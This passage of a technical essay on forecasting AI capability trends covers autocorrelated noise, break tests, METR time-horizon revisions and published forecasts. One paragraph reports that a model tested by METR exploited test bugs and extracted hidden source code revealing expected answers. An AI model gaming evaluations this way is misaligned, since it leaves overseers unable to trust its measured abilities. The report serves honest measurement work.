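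Real curves are also much scarcer than simulated ones. *Context-Aware Learning Curve Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, a successor to LC-PFN presented at a 2026 conference, reports that training directly on real curves often overfits. Its remedies include stopping training early and giving the network extra information about each curve's context.

Real examples of capability trends over time are even scarcer, so a forecaster would probably have to write a new simulator. It would need to produce rising series of 10 to 40 points, whereas Lee and colleagues' shortest simulated curves had 50. Short series aren't necessarily an obstacle, since their network had the lowest RMSLE on the 24 GPT-style curves, which have only seven points each. But those curves come from a planned experiment that varied only model size. The forecaster would also have to specify how often jumps occur and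 how large they are, the facts that a short series leaves most uncertain.

Comparing several networks trained on the same simulator can reveal some errors. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) separated errors caused by an unsuitable prior from errors in approximating the forecast that the prior implies. The approximation was generally very good but was worse for data that were rare in the simulations, even in larger networks. Separately trained networks tended to disagree on these rare data, and averaging their forecasts helped. An unusual jump could easily be rare in the simulations, so disagreement would be a useful warning. But agreement doesn't show that the simulator resembles the real process. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) warns that a serious mismatch can make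 the stated bounds unreliable, and all networks trained on the same simulator would have the same mismatch.

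## When the noise is not independent

The methods described so far mostly treat the errors around the curve as independent. AI data violate this assumption in several ways, so the stated uncertainty is usually too small and noise can look like a jump.

The simplest model of dependent noise is the autoregressive model of order one:

e_t = φ·e_(t−1) + η_t

Each error keeps a share φ of the previous error and adds an independent shock η. Neighbouring errors then have a correlation of φ, called the autocorrelation, and errors k steps apart have a correlation of φ^k. For estimating an average, n such points carry about as much information as

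n·(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

independent ones. With φ = 0.6, 30 points are worth about 7.5, so the standard error of the average doubles. (The formula is for long series, and the exact figure for 30 points is 8.0.) The slope of a line through 30 evenly spaced points suffers nearly as much, with a standard error 1.8 times the one for independent noise.

### Where the dependence comes from

Models from one developer share training data, code and methods, so if one model lies above the trend, its successor probably does too. *PhyloLM* (2024) measures how closely language models are related from the similarity of their outputs, and this distance predicted about 48% of the variance in their benchmark scores. Part of that is because models of similar ability produce similar outputs, so the figure isn't an estimate of φ. But ten models from two developers probably provide much less information than ten independent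 points. Treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow, and one developer's run of strong releases can look like a break in the trend.

Testing models on the same tasks correlates their errors, which makes the overall level of the trend less certain but its slope more certain. Suppose every model's error has variance s² and every pair of errors has correlation r. The average error of n models then has variance s²·(r + (1 − r)/n), which never falls below r·s², however large n is. With r = 0.5, averaging 17 models is only as precise as averaging 1.9 independent ones. The variance of the slope, however, is 1 − r times what it would be with independent errors of the same size, because an error that raises all the points equally doesn't change the slope. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of METR's trend more than any single horizon.

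That argument fails if a set of tasks favours new models over old ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that many of the estimates changed at once when METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved the tests to different software.

| AI model | Old horizon, minutes | New horizon, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
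| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The oldest estimates fell and the newer ones rose, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The new figure is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR points out that the interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites overlap substantially, so the change is more surprising than it looks. A different revision could have flattened the trend instead. Joining old scores to new ones without re-estimating them can create a false break where they meet.

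Keeping only record-setting models biases the scores upwards, because a model is more likely to set a record when its error is positive. If ten equally capable models had independent errors, the best score would on average be 1.5 standard deviations too high. For recent ECI records, whose 90% intervals are about six points wide, that would be 2.8 points, or roughly two months of progress at the recent pace. A constant bias doesn't change the slope, but if developers release models more often, each record is the best of more attempts, so the bias grows and the trend looks steeper than it is. The bias also grows fastest at the start of a series. If models didn't improve at all, the highest score so far would still rise by an average of 1.5 standard deviations over the first ten models and by only 0.3 over the next ten, which would look like a slowdown.

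The last problem is unequal precision, which violates the assumption that errors are identically distributed. On METR's old suite, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, a factor of 11.5, while the interval for the March 2023 GPT-4 spanned a factor of 4. The new suite narrowed the Opus 4.5 interval to a factor of 4.3. Ordinary least squares gives both points the same weight, even though the points at the ends influence the slope most. When the newest points are the noisiest, the usual standard error formula understates the uncertainty of the slope, and a single lucky result can look like an acceleration.

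### False breaks and missed ones

Positive autocorrelation produces runs of errors on the same side of the curve, and a low run followed by a high one looks like a level shift. Suppose a flat series has 30 points and φ = 0.6. A test that compares the average of the first 15 points with that of the last 15, at a nominal 5% level, gives a false alarm roughly 30% of the time. Searching for the break date that fits best raises the false alarm rate further.

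Climate researchers have struggled with autocorrelated noise for years. *An MDL approach to the climate segmentation problem* (2010) warns that positive autocorrelation is easily mistaken for shifts in the mean. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), a study of temperatures in central England, says that ignoring autocorrelation can make conclusions about breaks drastically wrong. In *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026), the evidence for a surge in the rate of global warming after 1974 is no longer strong enough once the model includes autocorrelation.

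Conversely, a real break makes the noise look autocorrelated. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (Fang and Siegmund, 2020) found that the resulting bias in the autocorrelation estimate can seriously reduce a test's power. For example, if a long, flat series with independent noise has a step of two noise standard deviations halfway through, anyone who assumes a constant mean will estimate φ at about 0.5. A test that corrects for that much autocorrelation will need much stronger evidence to detect the step.

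Assuming autocorrelation to be safe therefore makes real changes harder to detect. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) applied an autoregressive test to independent noise. Power fell steadily as the assumed φ rose, and for a change of half a noise standard deviation, the detection rate dropped to near zero even at moderate values of φ. Ignoring real autocorrelation and raising the threshold to compensate doesn't work well either. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) did this for a step in a series of 80 points, setting the threshold to keep false alarms at 1%. When autocorrelation was high, the test still missed many more steps, and dated steps less accurately, than one that modelled the noise correctly.

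Flexible curves have a similar weakness. A Gaussian process with i.i.d. noise can fit a run of similar errors only by bending the curve, which shortens the fitted length scale. Autoregressive noise has the covariance σ²·φ^|i − j|, but a forecaster could also use that formula as the kernel of a rough curve. The two models fit any data equally well and give the same forecast for the next measurement, but they differ on whether a rise near the end of the series was a gain in capability or an error that will fade.

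A regression tree can give a run of correlated errors its own leaf, as if the trend had jumped. The average of the last five errors exceeds 1.2 standard deviations in either direction only 0.7% of the time if the errors are independent, but about 10% of the time if φ = 0.6. In a tree model that assumes independence, putting five points with an average error of 1.2 standard deviations in a separate leaf makes the data about 37 times more likely, which is often enough to overcome BART's prior against another split. BART extends its last leaf indefinitely, so a temporary error would then shift every later forecast.

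### A break test on overlapping windows

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer, tests for a break in a series whose values depend on each other because of how they are calculated. Its "G-factor" is the first principal component of benchmark scores, which is the weighted combination that accounts for the most variation between models. If every model that does well on one benchmark also does well on the others, G accounts for nearly all of that variation.

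Krakauer ordered 22 models by release date and added them one at a time, each time recomputing the share of variance that G explains on four benchmarks. This gives a sequence of shares s₁, s₂ and so on. The CUSUM statistic adds up their deviations from the overall average:

C_k = (s₁ − s̄) + (s₂ − s̄) + … + (s_k − s̄)

C_k stays near zero if the shares fluctuate at random, but if they start high and later drop, it climbs to a peak at the drop. Krakauer compared the largest excursion of C_k with those from 10,000 random reorderings of the sequence, got a p-value of 0.004, and placed the break in early 2024.

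As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* acknowledges, successive values have all but one data point in common. The share after 21 models uses the same 20 models as the share before it, plus one more. Running averages of independent numbers overlap in the same way, and the averages of the first 20 and the first 21 have a correlation of 0.98. The original sequence therefore drifts slowly, while the shuffled ones jump about and rarely build up a large excursion, so a small p-value would be likely even if every model came from the same population. Shuffling the models and recomputing every window would preserve the overlap, but it wouldn't address Krakauer's other caveat, that the test doesn't distinguish a gradual trend from a structural change.

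The drop is small, from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3%. Krakauer's comparison of separate periods avoids the overlap and shows a larger change. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 0.73 among seven models over the next six months. But with so few models, that difference is less than one standard error for any single pair of benchmarks, so the G-factor gives little independent support for a break in 2024.

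### Shared effects for tasks and runs

Nguyen and Fithian's refit of METR's data builds dependence into the model. Their curve for converting human time into difficulty is only the average part of it. The difficulty of task i is

θ_i = f(log₂ T_i) + ξ_family + ε_i

T_i is the time task i takes a human. ξ is a random effect shared by all tasks in the same family, and ε_i is specific to task i. If a family is unusually easy, ξ is negative for all its tasks, so an AI's success on several of them is partly evidence about the family rather than separate evidence about the AI. The sizes of both effects can vary with task length.

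*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post by Jonas Moss, shows how large such differences can be. In Moss's model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. This variation in difficulty barely changes the 50% time horizon but greatly changes the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's 80% horizon is 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for tasks drawn at random. METR's own figure is about 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar Bayesian model had given 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent AIs, so the result depends heavily on how one models the noise.

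Repeated runs are the other source of dependence. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of AI–task pairs, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The random difficulties explain part of this gap. To cover the rest, they use a beta-binomial distribution. For each pair, the model draws a success probability from a beta distribution centred on the value that the AI's ability and the task's difficulty imply. All runs then use that probability, which gives any two of them a correlation ρ. The information in n runs is worth

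n/(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent runs. With an illustrative ρ of 0.5, eight runs are worth 1.8. If the AI has an even chance on average, all eight runs agree 39% of the time, compared with 0.8% under independence. Running the same tasks more often therefore soon stops helping.

To calculate a time horizon, Nguyen and Fithian average over the random effects, as if the AI faced a new task from a new family. Their confidence intervals for comparing models of the data also use the 79 families as the unit, not the 228 tasks or the thousands of runs. But they estimate each AI's ability as a separate constant, with no shared effect for AIs from the same developer. Their model gives better-justified points for the trend plot but doesn't measure how dependent the errors around the trend line are.

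### METR's correction of March 2026

Resampling the data cannot reveal an error in the formula that every resample uses. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes such an error. METR fits a separate success curve to each AI, and until 3 March 2026 its software subtracted a penalty of β² from the quantity it maximized, where β is the curve's steepness. The penalty made every curve too shallow.

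The mistake had opposite effects on strong and weak AIs. A strong AI passes most of the suite, so METR has few tasks hard enough to show where its success rate falls to 50%. A shallower curve with about the same overall success rate reaches 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the estimated horizon. For a weak AI, a shallower curve shortens the horizon. The mistake therefore exaggerated the growth in horizons. Correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

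METR also tried other reasonable choices, and most of them lowered recent 50% horizons too. The effects were largest for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the upper limit of the task suite.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to 9 hours |
| Use private tasks only | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
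| Adjust for errors in task lengths | Falls to about 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use private tasks only and adjust for errors in task lengths | Falls to about 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the first row, a better record oddly produces a shorter horizon. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and removing them makes it fall more steeply. METR stresses that the adjustment for task lengths is very uncertain, but finds that reasonable choices generally give horizons within the published intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction. Still, errors that push the newest horizons the same way don't cancel out when a forecaster fits a trend. Going from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes removes more than one doubling, or about five months of progress at the 131-day doubling time.

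### Remedies for short series

A forecaster can keep the fitted line and widen its interval with autocorrelation-robust standard errors. The usual version, by Newey and West, adds up the estimated covariances between errors one step apart, two steps apart and so on, with decreasing weights. A common rule stops at two steps for a series of 17 points, the number of ECI records. If φ = 0.6, the variance of the average should be four times the i.i.d. value, but the two-step sum only doubles it, even when the correlations are known exactly. Estimated correlations are also usually too low. With 17 points around a fitted average, the estimate of a true φ of 0.6 is roughly 0.4, give or take 0.2.

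TasteVal resamples errors one at a time, which breaks up short runs of similar errors. A *block bootstrap* preserves these runs by resampling blocks of neighbouring errors. But 17 points contain only four separate blocks of four, and longer blocks would leave even fewer to resample. Shorter blocks would give more to resample but would break up the runs.

The hierarchical bootstrap has more groups to resample, because METR's suite has 79 task families. METR resamples families, then tasks within them, then runs. It does this separately for each AI, which suits an interval for a single AI's horizon. For an interval on the gap between two AIs, or on the slope of a trend, the forecaster should use the same resampled tasks for every AI, so that shared errors can cancel. Resampling tasks still does not make up for having few AIs. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend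 because it contained only seven frontier models.

The forecaster can also model the correlation directly. In a Gaussian process, this means replacing the i.i.d. noise with a second kernel, for example one that correlates errors for models from the same developer or released close together. BART can also use correlated errors if each tree's update accounts for them. For break tests, *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) describes either estimating breaks and autocorrelation together or removing the autocorrelation first and then applying an ordinary test. Fang and Siegmund use the breaks they find to re-estimate φ, then search again if their first value was poor. With one or two dozen points, all of these methods depend heavily on the prior or the starting value.

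*Conformal prediction* avoids modelling the noise. It collects a method's errors on past forecasts and makes the new interval wide enough to have covered the required share of them. The guarantee requires the past and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which is false for a drifting trend. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give recent errors more weight and prove that

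coverage ≥ target − Σᵢ wᵢ·dᵢ

Here wᵢ is the normalized weight on past error i, and dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the errors would change if observation i and the new one were swapped. If the trend drifts slowly, recent observations have a small dᵢ and the loss is modest. After a jump, dᵢ can be close to 1 for every past observation, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

Even without a jump, a series can be too short to give a finite interval. An unweighted 90% interval needs at least nine past errors, and a 95% interval needs 19. If each error gets 80% of the weight of the one after it, no interval above about 80% is finite, however long the series. The past errors must also come from forecasts that look as far ahead as the new one. Four years of ECI records contain only three non-overlapping one-year forecasts, because the first year is used for fitting.

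When the data can't determine φ, a forecaster can still calculate how much autocorrelation would make a result insignificant. Dividing F by (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) gives a rough correction. The invented 20-point series from the section on detecting breaks had an F of 5.33, against a threshold of 3.63 for a date fixed in advance, so an autocorrelation of 0.19 would be enough to make that break insignificant. TasteVal's compute multiplier had an F of 26.5. An autocorrelation of about 0.57 would reduce that to 7.2, which was not significant in TasteVal's simulations.

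## Forecasting after a break, and allowing for the next one

A forecaster who accepts that a trend has broken still has to decide how much of the old data to use. Data from before the break bias the estimated slope towards the old pace, but a slope fitted only to the few points after the break is noisy. The economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that keeping some of the old data can reduce forecast errors even when the break is real.

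### How much old data to keep

Suppose the forecaster fits one line before the break and another after it, then averages the two slopes with weight w on the old one. If the true slope changed by δ, and the two estimates have variances v_old and v_new, the expected squared error of the average is

w²·(δ² + v_old) + (1 − w)²·v_new

and the best weight on the old slope is

w = v_new/(v_new + v_old + δ²)

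The table applies this to an invented series that resembles the ECI. The series has a new record every three months, eight records before the break, and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. At the break, the slope increases by 7.2 points per year, as Epoch estimated for April 2024.

| Records since the break | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the new slope alone, points a year | 5.1 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
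| Best weight on the old slope | 33% | 16% | 5% | 2% |
| Typical error with that weight | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The old slope helps for less than a year. Even then, the best weight depends on δ, which the forecaster doesn't know, and searching for the most striking break tends to exaggerate δ. Pesaran and Timmermann suggested choosing the window by back-testing or averaging forecasts from several windows.

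In January 2026, METR gave doubling times for three periods. The forecasts in the table start from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes.

| Data from | Doubling time, days | Forecast 73 days later | Forecast one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196.5 | 6.9 hours | 19 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 130.8 | 7.9 hours | 37 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 88.6 | 9.4 hours | 93 hours |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, and METR's revised estimate of the new model's horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes. All three forecasts were too low, and the one from the shortest window came closest. The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR's March 2026 correction also lowered Opus 4.5's horizon, to 293 minutes. Starting from that figure, the forecasts are 6.3, 7.2 and 8.6 hours.

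One model's result isn't enough to show which window is best. The highest and lowest of the 73-day forecasts differ by less than half a doubling, while the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 alone, 170 to 729 minutes, spans more than two doublings. Opus 4.6's horizon of 719 minutes lies inside that interval. Some of the error cancels when both models are tested on the same tasks, but Opus 4.6's horizon depended more than any other model's on how METR chose to analyze the data.

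After a year, the forecasts would differ by more than two doublings, but by then even the slowest trend would have passed 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its old task suite unreliable. In the forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher similarly calculates that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making forecasts for the year, the researcher already thought they were much too conservative.

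Shorter windows also give more extreme estimates. In *AGI Progress Journal* on 20 February 2026, akimakov listed METR's doubling times as 182.7 days for the whole series and 122.6 days since 2023, and added a personal estimate of 45.5 days for the last six months. If that last pace held for a year, Opus 4.6's horizon would grow 260-fold, to about 3,100 hours. Poleg's dashboard, with data up to April, gives 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, close to the January figures.

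Another problem with the window that starts in 2024 is that part of its fast pace seems to have come from the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Models crossed most of that stretch in 2024. The horizon doubled about every 80 days from GPT-4o (5 minutes) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes), and every 113 days from there to Opus 4.5, though each figure rests on two noisy endpoints.

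Newer measurements have not resolved this. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR also warns that its tracker may skip some releases.

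Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially on the longer suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026. The forecasts from all three windows are also exponential, so the open question is how fast the growth is. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd estimated the time horizon of the best available models at 30 to 40 hours, a range that includes the middle forecast of 37. But Todd converted scores on Anthropic's benchmark index into hours, which assumes that the old relation between the index and the time horizon still holds.

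### Epoch's back-test of eight curves

Epoch AI's finding that separate lines for reasoning and other models suit three of its four capability measures came from a back-test, published in April 2026. The eight candidates were a single straight line, the two separate lines, a line with at most one break chosen by BIC, and five smoothly accelerating curves. The back-test used an expanding window:

1. Fit all eight curves to the data up to a cut-off date.
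2. Use each curve to predict the scores over the next six months.
3. Compute the root mean squared error.
4. Add one observation to the fitting data and repeat.

Epoch decided in advance to use six months as the main horizon, and also scored forecasts for the next model alone and for horizons of 3, 9 and 12 months. WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line forecast it best. The broad conclusions held whether Epoch used record-setting models, named releases or daily values. But when Epoch left out individual observations or short stretches of data, a different curve sometimes ranked first on a given measure.

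A forecaster could not have drawn the separate lines at Epoch's earliest cut-offs, January 2024 for the time horizon and June 2024 for the ECI, because the line for reasoning models had no points until the first ones appeared in September 2024. Any advantage from separate lines must come from later cut-offs, when a forecaster could already see that reasoning models scored higher.

From September 2024, developers advertised which models were reasoning models, but it was harder to know that this distinction deserved its own trend line. A forecaster in 2024 might equally have separated models that accept images from those that don't, or open models from closed ones. Epoch wrote its list of candidate curves in 2026, after the acceleration, so the choice of curves benefited from hindsight even though they were fitted only to past data. The line with a break chosen using BIC is closer to what a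 forecaster without hindsight could have used.

The test also has fewer independent forecasts than cut-offs, because only three six-month forecasts fit between June 2024 and April 2026 without overlapping.

A good six-month forecast is little evidence of which curve to use for three years. Suppose the ECI is rising by 15.5 points a year. The table compares a straight line with two accelerating curves whose annual gain is currently growing by 7 points each year. The hyperbolic curve, one of Epoch's eight, reaches infinity at a finite date.

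| Gain in ECI points after | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 7.8 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| Quadratic curve | 8.6 | 19.0 | 78 |
| Hyperbolic curve | 8.7 | 20.0 | 144 |

The two accelerating curves differ by 0.1 points at six months, far less than the error in a single score, but by 66 points at three years.

### Two published forecasts and what happened next

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data fit a coming plateau as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models:

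h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon in minutes, d is the release date, and γ is the ceiling. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, which had already passed. The curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minutes and METR fitted the exponential to logarithms. When errors are measured in minutes, a 10% error on the longest horizon in the data, 173 minutes, counts for far more than missing GPT-2's two-second horizon entirely, so the S-curve's fit depends mostly on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

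An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR had measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August, and doubling these implies a ceiling of roughly 3 to 4.6 hours. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the newest model in the fitted data, scored 4.8 hours on the same suite, though its interval extended below 2 hours. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and even METR's lowest alternative estimate for it, 5 hours 20 minutes, is above the ceiling, so the single S-curve failed as a forecast almost immediately.

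Ge and colleagues also fitted a model that separates reasoning from other capabilities:

h = γ₁·base(d)·(1 + γ₂·reasoning(d))

The base and reasoning terms are both S-curves in the release date, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This forecasting model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. By February, both it and METR's long-run trend had already underpredicted growth, but its main prediction is about the period after July.

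Later evidence leans against a plateau. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures don't show how much of the gain came after July, and they cover OpenAI's own work, not METR's tasks. Naam, also using OpenAI's data, finds that the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's trend implied. That supports slower growth on real work, which is a weaker claim than a plateau.

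Ge and colleagues say they meant to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. They argue that exponential growth continues only if new breakthroughs replace old ones as they run out. They prove this for a simplified model that multiplies several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. On a logarithmic scale, each S-curve contributes steady growth until its inflection point and almost none afterwards. The simplified model can only slow down on that scale, so it can't reproduce the acceleration of 2024. The fitted model can, because its reasoning term starts at zero and can grow quickly.

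A year earlier, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues had forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for AI agents to fix, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). They extended a straight-line trend in Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, by release date. They then used an S-curve to convert Elo into a benchmark score. In back-tests on 38 models, this two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points on frontier models, compared with 12.5 for an S-curve fitted directly to release dates. Predicting Elo from training compute instead of release dates raised the error to 19.7 points.

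Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for January 2026 of 54% for models in a simple agent program and 87% for the best agents, though the paper gives slightly different figures elsewhere. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast for the best agents was about 6 points too high, well within the back-test error. The same model scored about 74% in a simple agent program on the benchmark's public leaderboard, so that forecast was about 20 points too low, twice the back-test error.

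Reasoning models probably explain much of the miss. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored the growing amount of computation models use when answering and might be too conservative. They also expected elaborate agents to lead simple ones by about 33 points. That lead had been about 29 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but was only about 7 with Opus 4.5. At the top, the forecast may have been too high partly because the S-curve assumed a ceiling of 100%, which agents can't reach on a benchmark with faulty tasks.

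### Breaks that recur at random

All these forecasts assume either that no further break will come or that its form is known. In 2006, Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Timmermann proposed a model in which breaks recur. Each segment between breaks has its own constants, drawn from a distribution that the model estimates from past segments. The model also estimates how long segments tend to last. To forecast, it simulates whether new breaks occur before the target date, draws new constants after each one, and averages the results. It forecast US Treasury bill interest rates better than a range of alternatives.

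The ECI has had perhaps one clear break, which gives two segments, so the distribution would come mostly from the prior. A simpler calculation shows how much future breaks could matter. Suppose changes in slope arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, independently of one another, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A change of δ that arrives u years from now has H − u years to act, so it moves the level at horizon H by δ·(H − u). Adding up the variance over all possible arrival times gives

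λσ²·∫₀ᴴ (H − u)² du = λσ²H³/3

With λ = 0.25, σ = 7 ECI points a year and H = 3 years, the variance is 0.25 × 49 × 27/3, or about 110. The standard deviation is therefore 10.5 points, or about eight months of progress at 15.5 points a year. These inputs are illustrative and correspond roughly to one slope change in four years, of about the size Epoch found in 2024.

The next table combines these breaks with two ordinary sources of error: a measurement error of 1.8 points and an uncertainty of 2 points a year in the current slope. It treats all three as independent.

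| Years ahead | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain at 15.5 points a year | 7.8 | 15.5 | 31 | 46.5 | 77.5 |
| Standard deviation without new breaks | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| Standard deviation from new breaks alone | 0.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 10.5 | 22.6 |
| Combined standard deviation | 2.2 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 12.2 | 24.8 |

Future breaks hardly affect a six-month forecast but account for most of the uncertainty in a three-year one. This is another reason a method can pass short back-tests and still give intervals that are much too narrow over several years.

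A forecaster should simulate the breaks rather than use a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, which would give too little probability both to an unchanged trend and to very large departures from it. With λ = 0.25, there is a 47% chance of no slope change in three years. In the other 53% of cases, the typical deviation is 14.5 points.

The rate λ is hard to estimate. If breaks arrive at random, one break in four years is compatible with a rate from about 0.006 to 1.4 a year at the 95% level. With σ fixed at 7, the standard deviation at three years could then be anywhere between 1.7 and 25 points.

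The assumption that slope changes average zero also matters. If every change were an increase of exactly 7 points a year, the standard deviation from breaks would still be 10.5 points, but the three-year forecast would rise by λ·7·H²/2, or 7.9 points. Level shifts need a different variance formula because a step moves the curve by the same amount however long ago it happened. Steps with a standard deviation of 7 points, occurring at the same rate, would add a variance of λσ²H, which gives a standard deviation of 6.1 points at three years.

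### Base rates from other technologies

Because AI trends have had so few breaks, a forecaster might turn to the history of technology. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined 37 technological trends and reported in 2020 that ten events had each brought more progress at once than the earlier trend would have brought in a century. One was the first nuclear weapons, which raised the energy an explosive of a given weight could release. Large jumps are probably less common than this list suggests, because the researchers partly looked for trends where they suspected one.

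Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress also makes the result depend on how fast the trend was moving. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Claude Mythos was about 10 points above where the earlier pace from Opus 4.5 would have put it, which is only about seven months of progress at that pace. A jump worth a century of progress would need more than 1,600 points. The AI Impacts count therefore can't be used to estimate λ for changes of a few points a year in a trend this fast.

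Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that forecasters should expect many discontinuities over the next decade. He thinks extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AIs can already do, but badly for tasks they can't yet do. A 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng listed none of the abilities that Erdil considers most prominent in 2025, such as programming and mathematics. Forecasters could not have extrapolated a trend from a benchmark on which every system scored zero.

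For such tasks, Erdil starts from what the human brain shows to be possible. He argues that AI developers already have enough computing power and data for most of them, but lack a good enough algorithm. He assumes that the total compute needed to find one lies between the amount used so far (at most about 10^30 FLOP) and 10^45 FLOP, with equal probability for each tenfold increase. If the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the fifteen tenfold steps, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

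The calculation gives a probability for a break that doesn't appear in any trend, but the result depends heavily on the upper limit. If that limit were 10^36 FLOP, the chance would be 50% before it is halved. Erdil himself thinks 10% is too low, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute during training and use.

### Breaks with a known driver

A forecaster doesn't have to treat every future break as random. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link the time horizon to spending on research compute, which includes both training and experiments. In their model, more compute helps directly through larger training runs and indirectly through experiments that improve algorithms. If horizons and compute have both grown at constant rates, then

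future horizon growth = (past horizon growth/past compute growth)·future compute growth

If compute growth halves, the horizon's growth rate also halves, so its doubling time doubles. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, an AI that can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

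A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the growth they require comes after it. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone that was due in 2029 arrives two years after the slowdown instead of one, and a milestone that was due in 2031 arrives six years after it instead of three.

To test the link, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the slope was similar across families and benchmarks. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, and they don't consider the evidence decisive. Most of the horizons were also estimated from other benchmarks.

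The model's weakest point is its assumption of a constant growth rate from 2019 to 2025. If the time horizon sped up in 2024 without a matching change in compute, the ratio in the formula isn't constant. Using the doubling time since 2023 would raise the estimate of past horizon growth by half and bring the milestones forward, although a compute slowdown would still delay them. Whitfill and colleagues also exclude a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems that do research speed up algorithmic progress without more compute.

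METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic bears on that exclusion. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration. Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of it. If so, the slope could keep rising as the models improve, and even a forecast that extends the new, faster line would then underestimate progress. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which finds that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

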